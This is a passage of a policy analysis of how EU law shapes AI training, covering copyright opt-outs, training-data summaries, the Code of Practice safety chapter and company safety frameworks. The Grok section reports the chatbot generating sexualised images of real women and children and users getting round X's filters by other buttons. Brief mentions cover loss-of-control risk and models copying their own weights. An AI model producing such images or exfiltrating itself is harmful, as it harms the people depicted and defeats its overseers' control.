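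Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, delivered an opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. Szpunar (2026) recommends that the judges not answer the questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained on the articles at issue and training is not an "online use" of them. Szpunar adds, for completeness, that the data-mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, had gone further and argued that training as such is not copying. Szpunar thinks that it does involve copying, which is why developers need the exception.

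The opinion is stricter about chatbot answers. Gemini can look up web pages while it composes a reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar thinks this can infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot bypasses a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original, though anyone may repeat the facts. Google would be responsible if such copying were part of its business model or if it had taken no credible measures to prevent it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar sees no territorial obstacle to applying the publishers' right here.

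Google could meet all of these conditions with deployment controls, so a judgment that followed the whole opinion would not have to change what Gemini learns in training. The judges are now deliberating. If they follow Szpunar's advice on training, they will also leave open whether EU copyright law can protect works against training done abroad, which he treats as part of the hypothetical questions.

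### The copyright duty in the AI Act

The copyright policy that Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires must cover, in particular, finding and respecting opt-outs from data mining. The opt-outs come from a 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. Article 4 of that directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it, without a licence or payment, for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights, in machine-readable form for online material, and a developer then needs their permission.

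The AI Act adds little for training in Frankfurt, because the copyright directive already applies there. Recital 106 makes a broader claim, that providers should follow the required copyright policy wherever the copying took place. *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) explains that the purpose is to stop any provider from gaining "a competitive advantage in the Union market" by training under weaker rules.

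Critics object that this stretches European copyright beyond Europe. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, contrasts copyright, which is territorial, with the AI Act, which applies to models made available in the EU. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), local copyright rules govern training abroad even if the developer later releases the model in Europe. One could then argue that Article 53 requires almost nothing of a developer in Texas, because it requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a developer can't breach that law by copying in Texas if it doesn't apply there. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) adds that the claim to cover foreign training appears only in the recital, not in the binding article.

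Poesen discusses the reply from some scholars that the duty is a "market entry requirement". On this view, copying in Texas does not infringe European copyright, but a developer that ignored European opt-outs while copying cannot legally sell the resulting model in Europe. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, also takes the view that the duty binds providers wherever they trained. It notes that the EU court has often decided where an infringement happens by looking at which public the conduct targets, for instance in trade mark cases.

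The targeting argument is weak for training, which isn't aimed at any public. The market-entry reading seems better, since Article 53(1)(c) refers specifically to the opt-outs and would have almost no effect on frontier developers if it applied only to training in the EU. But this reading gives rightsholders less than copyright law would. The Lisbon novelist probably can't sue a developer for infringement merely for having a poor policy, and has to hope that the AI Office acts.

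No court has settled which copyright law applies to models sold in the EU. France's copyright advisory council began studying the question in April 2025, according to ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models*. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, finds that the conflict over which law applies leaves developers outside the EU uncertain.

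### How a website refuses training

Most websites that opt out use a text file called robots.txt, in which the owner names crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and lists the parts of the site that each should avoid. The file doesn't block anything, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, commits developers to obeying these files.

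Until now, an owner who wanted to refuse AI training had to name each developer's crawler separately, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, Google's Google-Extended entry lets a site keep its pages out of training for future Gemini models without affecting its place in Google's search results. Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to opt out. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), even a sentence in a site's terms of use might count if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Developers with capable language models would struggle to argue that they couldn't read the terms.

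On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said that they would honour a single robots.txt entry refusing training by all of them. An Anthropic engineer wrote the specification, which is still a draft. It lets site owners refuse AI training as a purpose, without naming individual crawlers, and exempt parts of a site, such as a press kit. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have set no date. Owners who already block all crawlers will still have to add the new entry to refuse training, because the draft does not treat a general block as a refusal, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*.

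These opt-outs have two large gaps. They protect websites rather than authors, so the Lisbon novelist cannot use them to stop a developer from collecting passages that fans have posted elsewhere. They also do not affect pages that a developer collected before the owner added the entry.

Where developers do honour an opt-out, the effect is worldwide, as it was when Meta left out Europeans' posts. A newspaper in Ohio can use the same entry as one in Ghent. But it's hard to tell how much of this Europe caused. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI presented the shared entry as a way to save website owners trouble. OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot's opt-out and Google-Extended in August and September 2023, before legislators had agreed on the AI Act and as American authors were beginning to sue. The 2019 directive was already in force and gave opt-outs legal weight they lacked in most other countries,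 so it probably contributed.

Britain provides a clearer case of cause and effect, though it doesn't involve training. In June 2026 its competition regulator imposed a binding requirement on Google, which had been developing a control that lets sites keep their pages out of AI answers in search. Google planned to test the control with a few British site owners and then offer it everywhere, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that the control has no effect on AI training. The British case fails the second condition of the test of influence and seems to meet the other three.

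### The public summary of training content

Rightsholders also need a way to check whether developers respect their opt-outs. Szpunar refers them to the summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider to publish.

Providers fill in a template from the European Commission. They state which public datasets they used, whether they licensed private data, whether they trained on users' data or synthetic data, which crawlers they ran, and how they dealt with opt-outs and illegal content. For scraped pages, they list the top tenth of web domains by the amount of content taken from each, with a lower requirement for small companies. The list would therefore rarely include a personal blog, and it would not show which pages the developer took from a large site.

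The amounts are even less precise, because providers report text in only three bands: under a billion tokens (fragments of text, often a short word), from a billion to ten trillion, and above ten trillion. A developer that removed every pirated book from its training data before building its next model would probably report the same band for both models.

Many providers have disclosed even less than this. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* on 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Its researchers found 39 summaries, largely by hand because simple searches did not turn them up. They graded 38 of these for transparency and usefulness against the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between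 C− and D for usefulness. The researchers think another 20 models should have a summary but don't, not counting models for which enforcement starts only in 2027.

The grades are the lab's own judgement, and it calls its analysis preliminary. The omissions it describes are more telling, because anyone can check them against the published summaries:

| Subject | What the lab found |
|---|---|
| Websites crawled | No provider named specific sites |
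| Crawlers | Some providers, including Mistral, did not identify theirs |
| Public datasets | Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition |
| Illegal content | xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse |
| Wording | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content |

If a summary doesn't name the edition of Common Crawl used, a rightsholder can't look up which pages that edition contained. Nobody can use the summaries to check claims already in court either. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, but the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

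Providers also differ over which models need a summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledges that OpenAI might not have to publish a second summary if Luna is Sol's base model and the two do not differ significantly. It still plans to count such pairs separately in future, because it considers both to be frontier models with systemic risk. The other summaries give that approach some support. Google covers a whole model family in one document, but Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries, which often show important differences between models in the same family.

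Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax. The lab names DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies that have released recent models without one. A company that does little business in the EU faces few consequences for ignoring the form.

### Whether the data changed or only the paperwork

Providers published summaries of their training data because the AI Act required it, and the summaries are available in every country. Writing a summary does not in itself change how a model is trained. A disclosure duty could still affect the choice of data if a company's lawyers would rather drop a source than name it in public. That pressure depends on companies naming their sources, and no provider has named the sites it crawled.

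The opt-outs are more likely to have changed training, because they remove pages from the data, which affects the model every customer uses. Opt-outs that developers obey meet the first three conditions of the test. The fourth is in doubt because the companies had commercial and American legal reasons to offer opt-outs and haven't credited European law. No developer is publicly known to have dropped a particular source because of EU copyright rules. The AI Act's copyright duty has probably made the opt-outs harder to abandon, which matters for future models but would not be visible in current ones.

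The EU could still change the underlying rule, which the 2019 directive requires the European Commission to review no earlier than 7 June 2026. According to a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (European Parliament, 2025), the data-mining exception does not fit AI training well, and the EU should harmonise opt-outs, require more transparency and set up fair licensing. Licensing would affect developers' decisions more than a better opt-out would, because they would have to pay for pages they now take for free unless the owner objects.

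Article 4 still had its 2019 wording when Szpunar delivered the opinion in November 2026. Any amendment needs a proposal from the Commission, agreement between Parliament and the member states, and then changes to national law. Developers will probably choose the data for their next few generations of models under the current exception.

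## The EU Code of Practice and developers' safety procedures

The AI Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk and reduce those risks, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough, how dangerous a model must be before its developer should stop, or who checks these decisions. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code of Practice to settle such questions. They took comments from more than 1,400 participants, including AI companies, academics and rightsholders, and the European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most powerful models, is the most detailed European text on how frontier developers should work.

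### How a voluntary code gains force

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to every provider that sells a covered model in the EU. The European Commission says that the Code adds nothing to those duties. Signing changes only how a company proves that it meets them. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to do this, so the Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow it.

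A company can comply with the Act without signing the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must then report its own measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how the company works.

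According to the think tank interface, the promises that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, unlike the Code, had no enforceable law behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

The Code's force has limits too. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office has to invite them to sign again if it updates the text. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027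 to comply.

### What the safety chapter asks for, and what reaches training

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments. Most result in documents or decisions about a model, but a few can change how a developer trains it.

| Step | What a signatory does | Can it change training? |
|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Describes its risk levels, its planned safeguards and who decides | No, it records a plan |
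| Risk identification | Examines four fixed risks and looks for others | No |
| Evaluation | Runs light tests during development and full ones before sale | Only if it acts on the results |
| Acceptance criteria | Decides whether to go on developing, selling and using the model | Yes, it can halt or delay training |
| Safety mitigations | Chooses safeguards | Yes, if it chooses one that works through training |
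| Security | Protects the weights and checks training data for tampering | Slightly |
| Outside assessment | Lets independent experts test the model | Only if it acts on the results |
| Model report | Describes the training and justifies the release to the AI Office | No |
| Incident reporting | Reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days | Only through what it learns |
| Internal responsibility | Assigns risk management to particular people and gives them resources | No, though those people may argue for changes |

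The four fixed risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and "harmful manipulation" (distorting what large groups or powerful people believe or do). For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen, estimates its probability and severity, and defines tiers based on what a model can do. In OpenAI's scheme, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons when it meaningfully helps a person with basic technical training make a known threat. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.

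Measure 4.2 is the part of the Code that most constrains training. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Suppose a developer finds halfway through a training run in Texas that its model will soon be able to plan attacks on power grids. Under the Code, it should add safeguards and reassess the risks before continuing, even though nobody in Europe can buy the model yet. But the company writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk itself. Although it has to justify them to the AI Office, one developer could stop and another continue after the same test result, and both might be following the Code.

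The developer chooses when to run the light tests, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computing. The full assessment must be finished before the model goes on sale, and under the Code, 20 working days per evaluation is enough for most risks. Pretraining is over by then, so a developer that finds a problem during the assessment will almost certainly try to fix it with post-training or filters.

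Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. A company may choose any that suit how it releases the model and will withstand attempts to get around them. A filter on the company's own servers can meet that condition for a hosted model, but it doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, so a developer of open models would have to rely more on training. The Code could therefore have the most effect on the training of open models, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main developers that publish weights, haven't signed it.

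One small rule does bind training directly. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, and they may not train on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. This keeps a little material out of training data and helps the tests stay meaningful for later models, since a test reveals very little about a model that has already trained on its questions.

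Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators assess a model before release, unless it is about as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out if somebody breaks its safety training.

The company must send the model report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report covers the training method and data, why the company finds the risks acceptable, and when those reasons would no longer hold. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. This gives the Office a rare view of planned training, but no power to approve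 it.

The chapter is most specific about incidents and staff. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involves its model, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of storage), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly only if the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. In October 2026 the Commission published a separate legal analysis with a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), because the measure on responsibilities most needed clarification.

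### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories:

- *Large American developers and technology companies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- *Others*: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

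Most signatories in the second group sell no models near the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter matters little to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the important signatories for frontier training.

OpenAI's stated reasons for signing the Code were partly commercial. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company called the Code a framework for complying with the Act and mentioned that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers. Google signed with reservations, warning that parts of the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development and use of AI.

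Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's position is that the Code adds no obligations, and each side is partly right. The Code has rules on which executive may supervise which, and Article 55 doesn't. But a company can ignore those rules and still comply with the Act if it can convince the AI Office that its own arrangement works. Because Meta didn't sign, it now has to do this for every duty.

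xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

No leading Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba don't appear to have explained why. Possible reasons are that they earn little in the EU and that signing would commit them to showing a foreign regulator unredacted reports on their most capable models. They would also have more work to do to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, lists the Code's measures alongside safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but names none for DeepSeek, Alibaba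 or Z.ai.

### Company frameworks before and after

Frontier developers were writing safety frameworks well before the Code. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced one, most of them to keep a promise made in Seoul. If the Code had an effect, it should show in the contents of these frameworks.

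There are some signs that the Code has influenced developers' safety procedures. Several developers added sections to their safety frameworks in 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and models that copy themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These additions match two of the four risks that the Code requires its signatories to assess. Drafts of the Code were public by then, but so was much research on the same dangers, so the Code may not have prompted the changes.

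OpenAI is a clearer example. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it described as focused on specific regulatory obligations (OpenAI, 2026). This framework covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its definitions of the weapons and cyber risks repeat the Code's almost word for word. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53, but that law has no category for manipulation, so OpenAI almost certainly restored that risk because of the EU.

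OpenAI's restored coverage of manipulation is thin, however. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for manipulation, although it sets three for each of the other risks. It also argues that monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing before release. The Code requires measurable tiers and model evaluations for all four fixed risks. The published text is only a summary, and the full version, which the AI Office sees, may say more. On the public evidence, though, the European rule added a heading to OpenAI's document but changed little about how OpenAI tests for manipulation, let alone how it trains its models.

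*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the best comparison of dated versions for the rest of the industry. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next, recording whether the company had strengthened, weakened, removed or moved each one. The individual counts are approximate because a language model did much of the first coding and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. The table sorts the main revisions by whether they came before or after the Code.

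| Revision | Position on the Code | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before July 2025* | | | | |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Signed later | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Signed later | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| *After July 2025* | | | | |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Signed | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Signed | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Signed | 56 | 4 | 26 |
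| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | Signed | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Safety chapter | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | Safety chapter | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Safety chapter | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Refused | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Excluding additions, about 87% of the changes in the two earlier revisions weakened public promises, compared with 73% for signatories after the Code. This improvement is small and based on very few documents, and it doesn't suggest that signing stopped companies from weakening their promises. The counts also weight trivial and important changes equally, and a company can weaken a promise because experience showed that it was badly written.

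Some revisions to developers' safety procedures removed important details or commitments. Google DeepMind revised its threshold for when a model's help with AI research becomes dangerous. The threshold no longer gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example and refers only to "historical rates". That is harder to measure, and the Code asks for measurable tiers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy loosened commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did, and dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

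By Zhu's strict count, companies did not properly identify 64% of these changes in their own accounts of the revisions. The Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, but Zhu points out that a company can meet this requirement with one sentence about a whole class of commitments.

A December 2025 assessment suggests that developers' safety frameworks started from a low level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure written commitments rather than practice. Still, five months after the Code appeared, the public frameworks lacked a good deal that it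 asks for. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything close to a dedicated executive for risk.

### Did the Code only write down existing practice?

The main objection to crediting the Code with any of this is that its drafters borrowed from the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with passages from the existing documents of more than a dozen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It doesn't assess whether any company complied, but it shows how much of the chapter had counterparts in documents the companies had already published. Siméon Campos, who worked on the mapping, describes the Code's model reports in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, as "basically system cards", the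 safety reports that several developers had been publishing with new models for years.

OpenAI's own account supports the objection. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), posted on 31 July, two days before fines became possible, explains how the company's work fits the Code. It lists testing before release, system cards, outside experts and a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, and says the company had done these things "for years". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. The only new item that clearly belongs to the safety chapter is the governance document from May, and the post mentions no change to training.

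A company has reasons to give this account, because it would rather look like a leader in safety than like one that needed a law, and admitting to a change in 2026 might invite questions about 2025. But OpenAI had an obvious chance to mention any change to its training that it had made for Europe and was proud of, and it didn't mention one.

Defenders of the Code can accept all of this and still argue that it matters because it turns the best practice of a few companies into a minimum standard for all of them. They can argue that this improves the procedures of companies that lag behind and makes it harder for the leaders to weaken theirs.

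The scores give some support to the idea that the Code could serve as a floor. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among its competitors would have scored 54%, three times the median. So even when the mapping finds a precedent for a measure, most other companies may still lack it, and requiring it of all of them would change a lot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took a similar view in 2025, describing the chapter as a minimum standard that might shape expectations worldwide. However, the Code mainly fixes which procedures a company must have, and the company still chooses the level of danger at which they take effect. The requirement that a framework be "state-of-the-art" could stop a single company from choosing a very lax level, but it offers less protection if all the leading developers relax together. Stelling and Murray's team found several companies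 measuring risk relative to their competitors, which makes that more likely.

xAI is the natural test of whether the Code improves lagging developers' safety procedures, since it was behind before it signed. Its framework was still a draft in February 2025, and that July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which researchers at rival companies publicly criticised. It signed the Code's safety chapter at the end of July, then published a finished framework on 20 August and a report on Grok 4 at about the same time. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted these publications, although the criticism alone might have been enough.

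xAI's later revisions are weaker evidence of the Code's influence. The August framework weakened or removed 17 of the February commitments and strengthened 10. A small revision in December mostly added or strengthened commitments, but it came just before California's SB 53 took effect, so California is at least as likely a cause as Europe. The June 2026 revision weakened 24 commitments and strengthened 10. xAI published no account of any of these revisions, though it may have given the AI Office the changelog that the Code requires. xAI now has the same kinds of documents as its competitors, but having them has not made its commitments firmer.

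Meta refused to sign the Code, yet its 2026 framework contains 57 new commitments, far more than any signatory added, and strengthened slightly more old ones than it weakened. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, and a company that has to explain its compliance through a gap analysis may end up copying much of the Code. SB 53 also binds Meta, and Meta started with fewer commitments than Anthropic. Any of these could explain the difference, but signing clearly doesn't predict which companies improve. The Code has so far produced no frameworks from the Chinese developers.

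Version 3.0 of Anthropic's main public safety policy shows that a signatory can still loosen such a policy, at least during the lenient first year. However, Anthropic moved the policy's commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, which it wrote for legal purposes and has to maintain. OpenAI also has both a voluntary policy that it can rewrite freely and a governance framework tied to the law. If this pattern lasts, companies will keep loosening and tightening their own policies, while the compliance documents set minimum standards that they can't drop without risking a fine. It is still unclear whether regulators will enforce those standards. Most of the demanding duties rely on companies' descriptions of themselves, as several civil society groups complained in an open letter in November (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has asked OpenAI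 and Anthropic how recent incidents changed their safety practices, and the answers could become the first real evidence of how the Code affects what companies do internally.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has made the minimum standard easier to meet. In August 2025 it released a template framework with sample wording that any developer may copy, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of existing company policies (METR, 2025). A new developer in Seoul or Abu Dhabi that starts from this text will adopt much of the European structure, possibly without thinking of it as European.

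### Why the procedures apply everywhere

Developers don't seem to run a separate safety process for Europe. OpenAI uses one governance framework for both the EU and California, with the same risk categories and tiers, and it describes tests of the model itself, not of a European version.

The costs make this likely, since one set of tests serves every market. If testers find that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the company can't limit that knowledge to its European staff. Security is even harder to split by region. A thief who copies the weights from a server in Iowa has the same model that Europeans use, so protecting it for Europe requires protecting it everywhere. A company also has one board and one head of research. It could in theory appoint a risk officer with authority only in the EU, but that officer would have no say over training in Texas, where the risk arises.

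Some of the paperwork does differ between the EU and elsewhere. OpenAI promises to update its model reports for models that fall under the EU Act, and considers every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need an update. Its Irish subsidiary is the legal provider in the EU, whose directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", while an American company is accountable to California. The AI Office gets the full reports and the public gets summaries. The timing of assessments can also differ, because the Code requires the full assessment only before a model goes on sale in the EU.

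The Code also lets companies decide how to respond to a bad test result, so a developer that follows the same safety process worldwide could still apply a fix, such as a filter, only in Europe. This is unlikely for a danger such as biological weapons, because people elsewhere could still use the model to build weapons that threaten Europe. It is more plausible for harmful manipulation, since a developer could tighten its rules only in Europe during an election there.

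## Rules on what models output

A government can also regulate what a model outputs to people on its territory and leave the company to work out how to comply. EU law largely treats AI agents this way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examines eight examples, including a customer service agent and one that manages a home's energy use, and finds that the laws that apply depend on an agent's effects on the outside world, not on its internal design.

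If a country bans AI images that undress real people, a company can post-train its image generator to refuse such requests, though a clumsy attempt may also make it refuse to retouch a swimwear shop's catalogue. The company can instead leave the generator alone and add a filter, usually a smaller model that checks the request and the uploaded photograph, then the finished picture before the user sees it. The crudest option is a regional block, which switches the feature off for everyone in the country. As with other rules, companies usually start with the cheap options, a filter or a regional block.

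Developers sometimes retrain a model instead of relying on filters, which work badly on harms that no single message reveals, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions over several weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians, to respond better to users in distress, and the new behaviour applied everywhere. But the most visible pressure on OpenAI at the time was an American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide rather than a foreign rule.

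### Grok and images of real people

X users can call on Grok's account in public replies. In late December 2025, many began asking it to edit other people's photographs to show the women and children in them in bikinis or underwear, and it posted the results publicly. TechSpot gives the rate as 6,700 images an hour. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample.

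Governments reacted quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images |
| 8 January | EU | Ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | UK | The media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X |
| 14 January | California | The attorney general began investigating xAI |
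| Mid-January | Philippines | Blocked Grok |
| 26 January | EU | Opened a formal case against X under the DSA |
| 3 February | UK, France | The ICO began its own investigation, and French police searched X's Paris office |
| 17 February | Ireland | The DPC opened an inquiry |

X first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. PBS reports that X justified this as a way to hold abusers accountable. The limit applied worldwide but had little effect. TechSpot found that it blocked only free users' requests in public replies. Free users could still edit pictures on the desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the X app, and the separate Grok app hadn't changed.

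On 14 January X also announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user in any country. It said Grok would stop generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear too, but only, in the words DW quotes, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also describes the first block as worldwide and the second as regional. A user in a country without such a law could therefore still ask Grok for a new picture of a real woman in her underwear.

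Neither change seems to have altered the model. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change a picture by clicking on it, choosing the edit button and typing a request. Trained refusals also fail, but their failures would be unlikely to depend on which button the user pressed. It looks much more like engineers had added checks to some ways of submitting a request and not yet to others. xAI may since have trained newer models to refuse, though outsiders would struggle to tell this from a better filter.

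The three governments that blocked Grok accepted this kind of fix. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in late January. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on the condition that X took the steps it had promised to prevent misuse. The blocks lasted at most about three weeks, and nobody is publicly known to have asked for retraining.

X explicitly tied the regional change to local law, so its cause is clear, and a government can extend the regional block by changing its law. Britain, for example, brought into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent that February. The worldwide change is much harder to attribute. X announced it four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom's investigation began, but also on the day California opened its own investigation, and after American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Foreign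 regulators probably helped, but it is doubtful that they would have secured the worldwide change without the pressure in the United States.

Commercial choices also help explain why the safeguards were so weak. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle argues that the company removed guardrails or never built them because it prioritized speed, edginess and market value. A company that sees permissiveness as a selling point has an extra reason to comply country by country, because a worldwide fix would remove that selling point everywhere.

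### The DSA case against X

The DSA case concerns X's duty, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce its risks, not the images themselves. The European Commission is investigating whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok to the platform, including illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok features that critically affect its risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The reporting duty is the closest the DSA comes to a check before release, but it applies to features, and the company has usually finished the model behind them by then.

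X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In these reports, X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting access, and classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because each of its three available versions is either part of X's service or a related system.

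Other lawyers are less sure how far the DSA extends. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) argues that the Commission may be able to act against a platform that builds in a generative system, but not necessarily against the system itself. On that view, the separate Grok app could fall outside the DSA. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reads the law more broadly. Platforms have to assess their "algorithmic systems", and CREATe treats the recommender systems mentioned in the DSA as only examples, so a general-purpose model inside a platform can count as a new source of risk.

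The broad reading could give the Commission some influence over training. Article 35 of the DSA lists testing and adapting algorithmic systems among the ways to reduce a risk, so the Commission could in theory argue that X should have adapted Grok itself. X would reply that a filter that works reduces the same risk. This would be hard to rebut, because the DSA lets platforms choose their measures as long as they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Commission would have to show that filters had failed and that only changing the model would work. The leaks in January would be some evidence that filters had failed, but not that the model had to change.

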